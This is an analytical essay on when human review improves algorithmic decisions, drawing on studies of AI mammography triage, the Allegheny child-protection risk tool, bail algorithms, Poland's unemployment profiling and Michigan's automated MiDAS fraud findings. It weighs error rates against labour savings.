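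The comparison leaves out cancers that both strategies missed. AITIC also could not compare interval cancers between the strategies, because every woman received the benefit of both.

A much larger Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, applied AI to past examinations. The 70 per cent with the lowest scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or 1.8 per cent. If those examinations had gone unread, about one in 6,700 would have contained such a cancer, compared with one in 1,800 in Córdoba. For 12 of the 107, both radiologists had recorded at least an intermediate suspicion of cancer, so not all were subtle. The same 70 per cent also contained 34.5 per cent of the interval cancers. Two radiologists had already failed to act on those, so leaving the examinations unread would have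 lost little, but the AI would not have found these cancers either.

Misses this rare are hard to monitor by checking a random sample. At the Córdoba rate, a sample of 2,000 cleared mammograms would contain about one missed cancer on average. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports the AITIC researchers' view that programmes would first need automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance.

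### Permission to leave them unread

European programmes can now buy a system for this purpose. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced the first certification under the EU's Medical Device Regulation for an AI that reports screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must still read every examination that the AI does not classify as clearly normal.

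The certificate allows this use but doesn't require any programme to adopt it, and some national guidelines forbid it, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. In Germany, Vara's home market, for example, the screening programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight will not apply to medical devices of this kind until August 2028.

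That German study, known as PRAIM, is also the main published evidence that Vara cites. It covered 463,094 women and found 17.6 per cent more cancers with AI, but radiologists chose when to use the AI. The study tested AI-supported double reading, so it provides no direct evidence about leaving mammograms unread.

Vara's monitoring software tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates and returns the site to full human reading if they go outside set limits. These rates can show that something has changed, such as the X-ray equipment. But a cancer in an unread mammogram adds to neither rate and may be found only months or years later, as an interval cancer.

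In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2025, before the AITIC results. They concluded that the evidence supported using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. Working alone, the systems had a pooled specificity of 92.4 per cent, so they gave false alarms to 7.6 per cent of women without cancer, compared with about 1.5 per cent in MASAI. Human readers are therefore especially valuable for deciding whom not to recall.

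### What the saved readings are worth

Reading screening mammograms is a small part of breast radiologists' work, so a percentage cut in reading is a much smaller percentage cut in their total work. Hovda and colleagues calculated that reading accounted for 6.5 of the 70.7 full-time radiologist positions at Norway's breast centres in 2024. Replacing one of the two readers with AI for every examination would save 3.3 positions, or about 4.5 per cent of the radiologists' total work.

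Extra recalls can cancel this saving, because each one takes a radiologist about an hour. By Hovda and colleagues' figures, the whole saving would disappear if the recall rate rose from 3.2 to about 4.9 per cent. The same timings allow a rough comparison of the Swedish and Spanish designs:

| Per 10,000 women | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Readings saved | 9,200 | 12,700 |
| Hours saved on reading | 153 | 212 |
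| Hours spent on extra recalls | 15 | 71 |
| Net hours saved | 138 | 141 |

Leaving almost two thirds of examinations unread would thus have saved hardly more time than having one radiologist read nearly all of them. The comparison is approximate because the two programmes differ, the increase in recalls in MASAI was not statistically significant, and the slower reading of tomosynthesis would favour AITIC. The extra recalls also helped to find more cancers. A programme that removed the last human reader to save labour could still lose much of that benefit if it did not also control recalls.

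The AI costs money too. If a radiologist's hour costs €120 (an invented figure), saving 138 hours is worth about €1.66 per woman screened. If licences, integration and checks cost more than this, the programme is paying for better detection rather than saving on labour. Hovda and colleagues also think the main benefit is more likely to be higher sensitivity. Earlier diagnosis could reduce treatment costs, but Hernström and colleagues had not finished their economic analysis when they published. In January 2026 Kristina Lång, who led the trial, was still calling for studies of cost-effectiveness.

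### Testing it elsewhere

MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country. Most of its radiologists were very experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. ecancer reports these limits and Lång's call for studies of later screening rounds. Ciurescu and colleagues found that AI accuracy varied so much between studies that each programme should test a system on its own population before using it.

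Results from Denmark were similar to MASAI's, though the reduction in readings was smaller. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI-assisted reading there found one more cancer per 1,000 women and reduced readings by 33.5 per cent. Recalls fell by 20.5 per cent, which would also have saved time on follow-up.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, has started recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years. If EDITH split these women into two equal groups and compared interval cancers between them, the margin of error would be about 12 per cent, down from about 30 per cent in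 MASAI. That would be enough to confirm or rule out a fall much larger than the inconclusive 12 per cent found in the Swedish trial.

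## Child protection and bail: officials who may overrule a score

A radiologist may have little to add to a screening system because both examine the same mammogram, but someone who answers a child-protection hotline hears the caller's account, which no database contains. A full human assessment should therefore be more likely to be worth the time it takes there, provided that staff notice when a score is wrong. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a test of this.

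### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County gave its hotline staff a risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how they used it. For each call alleging abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker knows what the caller said and can look up hundreds of data items on the family, including criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare.

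One statistical model estimates the chance that a child will be living away from home after an investigation, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. Each gives a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the tool flags the call for "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

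With the tool in place, staff still assessed every call and the county kept investigating as many as its resources allowed, so any gain had to come from choosing better which families to investigate. In a 2022 re-analysis with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that 25 per cent of investigations before the tool led the county to offer services or reopen an earlier case, compared with 33 per cent afterwards. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the rise.

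Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been feeding the tool zeros in place of real values. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens. Among 10,946 calls, the displayed score was exactly right in 22 per cent, too low in 53 per cent and too high in 24 per cent. Many of the errors were small, but 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had a flag appeared without one. Staff investigated the calls missing a flag at about the same rate as those that were correctly flagged.

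Staff also overruled low scores more often when the scores were wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services, compared with 15 per cent in the second.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Staff closed 34 per cent of all flagged calls and 43 per cent of those the tool had flagged by mistake, but the re-analysis contained only 41 mistaken flags. After adjusting for the type of allegation and the worker who took the call, Fogliato and colleagues found a hint of automation bias, with mistaken flags leading to more investigations, but that result was not statistically significant either.

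The fault also did not affect calls at random. Calls with scores that were too low may have involved more serious risks than even the corrected scores indicated, which would partly explain why staff investigated so many of them. Staff would still have had to notice those risks without the tool's help.

Full assessment thus protected the county against bad data. If that was its only benefit, it was an inefficient safeguard, because routinely comparing the tool's inputs with the original records could have exposed the fault without anyone assessing a call. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. Many of the workers had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and nobody knows whether people who start with a score on the screen will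 learn to do it equally well.

### Racial and income gaps

Fogliato and colleagues also calculated which calls the county would have investigated if it had selected the same number of calls solely by highest displayed score.

| Share of calls investigated | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
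| Racial gap | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| Income gap | 5 points | 1 point | 11 points |

The tool left the racial gap unchanged, but the gap would have been wider without the workers. They narrowed it by considering facts other than the score, and they followed the score equally readily for both racial groups.

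The calculation uses the faulty scores, so a tool that worked properly might have produced a different gap. A smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were better. To judge that, researchers would need to know what investigating the calls that staff closed would have found.

### New York judges compared with an algorithm

The same kind of missing information is the main difficulty in research on bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge is supposed to decide by predicting what the defendant would do if released. In New York, the only legal question was whether the defendant would fail to appear in court.

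Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to build an algorithm that predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The judges never saw its predictions, so the study compares judges alone with the algorithm alone. The judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear.

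Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. An algorithm can estimate this from released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have jailed the defendant for a good reason missing from the records. The estimated risk would then be too low, and the algorithm would look better than it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Cases went mostly to whichever judge was working that day, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, because their behaviour after release was known. They then asked which of these defendants a stricter judge should have jailed.

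Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7 per cent. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more, or a 32.9 per cent reduction by jailing the full 13.0 points more.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decided every case. It produced about 25 per cent fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail, or about 42 per cent fewer people in jail with no more failures. Racial disparities in jailing could fall at the same time. These figures are less certain because the simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. But the results were similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges knew.

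A later New York study by Ashesh Rambachan supports a more modest conclusion. It found that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News.

### Judges who override a recommendation

An algorithm that outperforms judges working alone may not outperform judges who can see its advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested the second comparison with 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

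A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict it equally well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct here means failing to appear or being arrested again before the case ends, and the rates cover only released defendants. A positive difference means that p in the override formula is below one half for that judge.

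To estimate the algorithm's rate, the researchers again used the near-random assignment of cases. Some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how risky that group is as a whole. The researchers extended the trend across all the judges to a hypothetical judge who would release the entire group.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better, and they give the same shares in their version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 69 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points.

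The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9 per cent. The researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone, which implies that the people they jailed were on average less risky than those they released. The estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that the judges were jailing the riskier people.

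The judges who did better overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar years of experience. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered, and former police officers were 24.6 points less likely to belong to the better group. That group is loosely defined, because it includes every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent. Together, though, these judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the rest raised it by 3.5.

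The two groups treated information outside the algorithm differently:

- The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict it.
- At the same risk score, the weaker judges demanded money bail 9.9 points more often. The better judges made more use of supervision and of conditions relating to drugs and alcohol.
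- When a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges released 5.6 points fewer people over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed.

In a survey, the better judges also gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Some of the better judges' advantage may come from choosing better conditions for release rather than from better prediction, since supervision or treatment may prevent misconduct.

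### Having information and using it well

Discretion improves decisions if the official has relevant information that the algorithm lacks, uses it well, and shares the aim of the policy.

The hotline staff and the judges both had information that the algorithms lacked. The staff had the caller's account and the correct records, and the judges had a report that could mention homelessness, mental illness or the details of the charge. Angelova and colleagues tested whether such information helped the judges. They trained another algorithm to imitate the judges using only the facts available to the original one, so the imitation left out anything else that influenced them.

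The imitations of the better and weaker judges performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so their extra information helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs and would have made better decisions by always following their own usual pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that an imitation of New York judges outperformed the judges themselves by a wide margin.

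The hotline staff seem to have used their information much better than the judges did, but they also had an easier task. They had to recognise scores that were wrong because of missing data, and they could see that data in the county's own records. The judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decisions matched the corrected scores more closely than the displayed ones. This shows that staff could compensate for the tool's errors, but leaves open whether they could improve on a tool that worked properly.

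Working conditions may also explain part of the difference. Hotline staff could look into a family's history, while the judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

### When the official wants something else

An official with good information can still make decisions worse by pursuing an aim different from the agency's. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an agency that can either act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to an official who knows more but has different preferences.

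Suppose that a county counts an unnecessary investigation as a loss of 3 and a missed case of abuse as a loss of 7. It will want to investigate whenever the risk is above 30 per cent. A call worker who finds investigations burdensome wants to investigate only above 50 per cent. The algorithm puts the risk in a particular call at 60 per cent. If the county acts on that alone, it investigates, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.20. If it leaves the decision to the worker, the result depends on how much the worker can find out:

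| Worker's extra information | Risk after the worker learns it (equally likely) | Worker's decision | County's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% or 65% | Investigate in both cases | 1.20 |
| Moderate | 45% or 75% | Close at 45%, investigate at 75% | 1.95 |
| Strong | 25% or 95% | Close at 25%, investigate at 95% | 0.95 |

Moderate information does harm because the worker closes the call at 45 per cent, when the county would still want to investigate. Strong information helps because the county would agree with both decisions. Xu proves that, in general, the agency gains from leaving the decision to the official only if the official's information can change the decision and the agency would make the same choice if it had that information. A rule that always requires a human decision will therefore make some decisions worse, unless the official's aims match the agency's or the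 official's information is perfect.

Xu uses Allegheny as an example and says its highest-scoring calls are automatically sent for investigation, but staff closed about a third of the flagged calls. The county studies do not show that workers avoided investigations to save effort. Staff had to consider things the score leaves out, such as the county's resources and whether it had recently investigated the family, so closing a high-scoring call can be correct even if the score is accurate.

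Judges also have other aims, including avoiding blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, possibly because judges feel less exposed when they can point to an algorithm. Some judges followed the recommendations more than others. An earlier version of the paper reports that this widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, whereas the Allegheny tool left the racial gap unchanged.

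Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to their usual practice, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

But differing aims probably do not explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge's overall strictness does not affect the comparison. The result was similar when they counted only violent crimes or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the other judges were not simply giving up accuracy to reduce them.

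Aims matter more in employment services. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses data from 2022 to study caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service, where an algorithm recommends support programmes for jobseekers who are unlikely to find work by themselves. The government wants to help those most at risk but also to raise employment overall, and the people at greatest risk are not always those who benefit most from a programme. A caseworker could therefore improve the decision even if the algorithm's prediction were perfect.

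In practice, the caseworkers did worse than the algorithm on both aims. They were worse at identifying people who needed no programme, as measured by the share of those left to search alone who found work. That share was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure. Overrides also lowered employment overall.

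Caseworkers did better than chance when they kept someone out of a programme because they expected that person to find work. Rambjer concludes that many of their other overrides served different purposes. For example, the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers corrected this by sending more natives. Employment among natives fell as a result, while employment among immigrants did not change. Discretion has worked better in social services, where research by Grimon and Mills, cited by Rambjer, found that people and an algorithm together improved outcomes.

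### Narrowing the right to override

If only some officials improve on the algorithm, an agency could let only those officials override it. Differences in skill between judges do seem to persist. A judge whose record in the first half of the bail study predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's was on average 0.69 points above it in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to rank them reliably, and judges' careers do little to show which of them are better. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as whether a defendant can afford bail.

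Removing the judges' discretion would save the court little labour. Hearings in about 11,000 cases a year, at five minutes each, take roughly 920 hours, and somebody would still have to tell defendants the outcome. Better decisions would save more. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, saving $2.8 million.

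The county could save labour on the hotline by letting the tool close the calls with the lowest scores. Staff investigated only a very small fraction of the calls whose corrected scores were in the lowest range, so a working tool could have closed those calls and prevented few investigations. But staff investigated around 30 per cent of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. If the county had closed those calls automatically while the fault lasted, none of these investigations would have happened, and no worker would have heard enough of the calls to notice the mistake.

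## Unemployment offices in Poland and Michigan: nominal review and no review

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer decide fraud cases, as Allegheny County could have done with its low-scoring calls. In most cases, nobody opened the file before the agency accused someone. At about the same time, Poland's job centres introduced software to decide what help an unemployed person could get. Clerks had the final say in every case but hardly ever disagreed with the software.

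### How Poland sorted the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to place every unemployed person in one of three "profiles". The labour ministry kept the scoring secret until a leak, and then a lawsuit by the digital-rights group Panoptykon, made it public. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska examined it answer by answer in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. The software used answers to 24 questions. Eight came from the person's registration, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A clerk filled in the other 16 during an interview by choosing from fixed lists.

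Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant that the person was harder to employ. Women received 1 point for their sex, people who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4, and people who thought the job centre should find them work received 7.

The total determined the profile, which determined what the job centre could offer. The shares in the table come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin research institute.

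| Profile | Points | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 22 | 2% | Job offers, with training or a business grant only in justified cases |
| II | over 22 | 65% | The full range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| III | over 59 | 33% | No regular programmes, only special ones that job centres rarely ran |

People in the third profile kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, which some may have preferred. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this profile may have cut off 300,000 to 400,000 people a year from most programmes.

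The clerk who did the interview could change the profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that clerks did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, although about half of them had done it at least once. Mazur, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, cites later work that puts the share below 4 per cent. At the ministry's rate, clerks would change 58 profiles in 10,000 and so correct at most 58 errors. The ministry's figures do not show how many of the changes were right.

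### Why the clerks agreed

Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per clerk. One short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day, for about 7 minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes. In 2015 more than two thirds of interviews took 4 minutes at most, which leaves about 15 seconds per question.

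AlgorithmWatch adds that clerks feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The software gave them reason to, because clerks who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning that the system registered all changes. Clerks who accepted the profile did not have to write anything. Correcting a wrong profile therefore took more time than accepting it and could attract an inspection.

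It is harder to tell how much the clerks trusted the computer. HIIG reports that many treated it as the definitive decision-maker, which describes what they did but not why. Dutch experiments give some reason to doubt that trust was the main cause. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave people a prediction that contradicted other evidence and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. Neither members of the public nor 1,345 civil servants were more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. But the civil servants took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them warier. Survey participants also weren't under the pressure of 60 interviews a day. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish clerks, argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive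 limits and neglected the policies, organisations, professional standards and technology around them.

The override rate understates clerks' influence, because they also chose which answers to enter. The 22 options for obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One clerk entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" for one whose problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The ministry monitored the step where clerks could openly disagree with the software, but clerks could also change the result by ticking a different box, which left no override on record.

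Since the software needed these answers anyway, letting clerks change the result took very little extra time. At 5.2 minutes each, 10,000 interviews take 867 hours. Assuming that changing a profile takes another 10 minutes, 58 changes add about 10 hours. Job centres would therefore have saved only about 1 per cent more time by removing the clerk's final say. They saved far more time compared with a proper assessment, which would take 5,000 hours at the invented agency's 30 minutes per case. Compared with before 2014, they may have saved no time, because the reform gave clerks a new interview to conduct without giving the offices more staff.

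### Asking for the clerk's view first

The Polish software displayed its profile without first asking clerks which one they would have chosen. A 2026 simulation of welfare decisions, *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, tested whether this order matters. Four open-source language models stood in for human reviewers and decided whether applicants were eligible. A mathematical model tracked how they divided their attention and how their trust in the algorithm changed.

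Over 16,070 decisions, reviewers corrected fewer of the algorithm's errors in routine cases if they saw its recommendation before forming a provisional assessment. The drop was 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the language model. When the algorithm was more accurate in routine cases, reviewers relied on it more in unusual ones, but only if they saw its advice first. Changes in attention did not reliably help applicants with missing documents or income from gig work, the people a careful reviewer might be expected to help most.

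All four models showed the same effect on routine errors, but language models do not tire after many interviews or worry about a supervisor. The paper presents the results as hypotheses to test on people, not as estimates of what people would do. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports related experiments in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later made mistakes, they were worse at spotting even obvious ones.

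Requiring clerks to make a real assessment of every case before seeing the software's answer would restore high human involvement, which takes 5,000 hours per 10,000 cases. An agency could instead require this for a random 5 per cent of cases, which would take about 250 hours and show how often clerks' own assessments differ from the software's. The sample would not correct errors in the other 95 per cent, but it could reveal a fault that affects many of them.

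### The end of profiling

Poland abolished profiling for reasons that had little to do with how carefully clerks reviewed the results. The country's human rights commissioner challenged the system in court. In June 2018, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that let a minister determine by regulation which personal data the job centres would use, because parliament should have set this out in law. It gave the provision 12 months to lapse. But the Tribunal upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile, so jobseekers did not gain a remedy that might have exposed individual mistakes.

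The government then proposed dropping profiling altogether from June 2019. Its memorandum to the lower house of parliament, Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, cited a 2016 survey of 327 job centres, in which 44.6 per cent said profiling did not help them direct assistance better and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed. More than half found the system too inflexible, because each profile came with a closed list of programmes. The memorandum also cited state auditors, who had found that many jobseekers did not understand some of the questions, which could put them in the wrong profile.

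### From a wage record to a fraud penalty

In Michigan, the agency removed human review on purpose. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $52 million, and Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes it as a system designed to save money by flagging fraud and taking human review out of the claims process. The law professor Steve Gray explained to Michigan Public (2015) how it turned a discrepancy into an accusation:

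1. MiDAS searched for claims in which the worker's information did not match the employer's.
2. It flagged the case.
3. It quickly issued a finding of fraud, without anyone looking at the case.
4. The agency demanded the supposed overpayment, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest.

In 2014 the agency recorded over 26,000 cases of fraud, more than five times the yearly average. MiDAS also checked old claims, some dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

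A claimant could tell the truth and still produce a mismatch, because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and correctly claims $300 a week for the remaining eight. Averaged over the quarter, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits. The agency asks her to repay the $2,400 in benefits and adds a $9,600 penalty, for a total of $12,000 before interest.

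Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency failed to properly notify people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time.

### What the state found when it looked again

In the first figures from its review, the agency had re-examined 22,427 cases decided by the computer, out of about 53,600 fraud cases in total, and found an error rate of 93 per cent, according to the Associated Press (2017). In Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), Sander Levin, the congressman who had asked for the inquiry, said that using a fully automated system violated federal law.

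*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, August 2017) gives the full results. They cover every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
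| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They still had to repay the overpayment, but not a penalty of four times that amount. In other cases the wage records were misleading, as in the example, and the person had done nothing wrong.

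The agency was reviewing its own work, and it left out another 4,955 cases that people had already settled on appeal. It also changed its categories between May 2017, when it referred to roughly 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", and August, when it counted 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. Staff may have done very little in some of these cases.

### Bad rules or missing people

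If investigators had also looked at the computer's 40,195 cases and brought the reversal rate down to 44 per cent, about 16,500 of the wrong findings would have been avoided and about 17,700 would have remained. By this rough estimate, the lack of human review accounts for slightly less than half of the computer's errors. The comparison is not controlled, because the agency did not refer cases to investigators at random. If investigators received the more doubtful accusations, the comparison understates how much they helped, and if they received the stronger ones, it overstates it.

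The investigators' 44 per cent is itself a very poor result, and the wage averages explain much of it. Halfway through the review, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings with some staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72 per cent of those reversals, about 4,950 cases. The agency sent out these false accusations despite the staff involvement. Allegheny's hotline workers noticed many wrong scores because they could see the correct records, but an investigator who sees only an average cannot tell which weeks somebody worked.

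A rule requiring weekly wage figures before any accusation could have prevented many of these errors without a full human assessment. Employers would have had to do some work to supply the figures.

Better wage data would not have been enough to establish fraud, though, because fraud requires intent. Two records that disagree may show that the agency paid too much, but not whether the claimant lied, misread a form or got a date wrong. Finding that out requires asking the claimant, so human involvement would have been most useful here if an employee had done so, and much less useful if the employee had only read the same records as MiDAS.

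Human decisions were also unreliable. In the year to September 2016, after the automatic findings had stopped, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of all cases they heard. Some of these cases may have concerned older decisions, and people often bring facts to a hearing that the agency never had.

In Poland, the rules were an even larger part of the problem. Mazur reports that the ministry set the formula to divide the unemployed in proportions it had chosen beforehand, at first 20, 60 and 20 per cent, to ration scarce programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the data about jobseekers were unreliable and that the designers fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. A careful clerk could move somebody from the third profile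 to the second but could not add places on training courses, and because there were too few, helping one person might mean turning away another.

### Who paid for the saving

*Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (Michigan Public, 2015) reported that state officials were still saying MiDAS saved money and streamlined the agency's work. That is plausible if only the agency's staff costs count. At 30 minutes per case, assessing the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone would have taken about 20,100 hours. But the agency later had to review every one of these cases, months or years after the accusations instead of before them. If each review took 30 minutes, the reviews used up all the staff time saved.

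A fuller account includes what errors cost the people accused. Let k be the staff cost of deciding a case, e the share of fraud findings that are wrong, A the agency's cost of correcting a wrong finding, and B the claimant's loss. The full cost per case is

k + e(A + B).

An agency that considers only k will prefer to let the computer decide, because k is then close to zero. A may appear years later in someone else's budget, and B appears in the budget only if a court requires it.

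Suppose an hour of staff time costs $50, so that an assessment costs $25, and take the reversal rates at face value. Letting the computer decide alone is cheaper only if

0.85(A + B) < 25 + 0.44(A + B),

which means that a wrong finding must cost the agency and the claimant together less than about $61. If investigators deserve credit for only a tenth of the difference in reversal rates, the threshold rises to about $610. The woman in the example received a bill for $12,000. Not every dollar of such a bill is a loss to society, since a wrongly collected penalty is money the state can return. But returning it later doesn't undo an eviction, or the hours that somebody spent fighting the accusation.

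By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, an average of about $470 for each reversed finding. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a new state law required a person to verify any finding of fraud, but the fourfold penalty was also set in law and the agency could not lower it by itself. Claimants went to court, and a federal appeals court concluded that MiDAS "did not allow for a fact-based adjudication" or give claimants a chance to present evidence, as quoted in another report in the database. The agency still kept using MiDAS and promised more data analysis and a better appeals process.

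In August 2024 the University of Michigan STPP (2024), a technology-policy programme, described a $20 million settlement that came after the people affected had waited nearly nine years. It puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. An equal split among all of them would give each person about $500.

Poland's job centres kept a clerk, but more than 99 per cent of the software's results stood, by the ministry's figures, so jobseekers still bore nearly all the harm from its mistakes. The clerk had met the jobseeker, could correct an obvious mistake on the spot, and was formally responsible for the profile. That has some value for 10 hours of work per 10,000 cases, even if the law might not regard it as meaningful involvement. A claimant in Michigan had to discover the accusation and then dispute it with an agency where nobody had made the decision.

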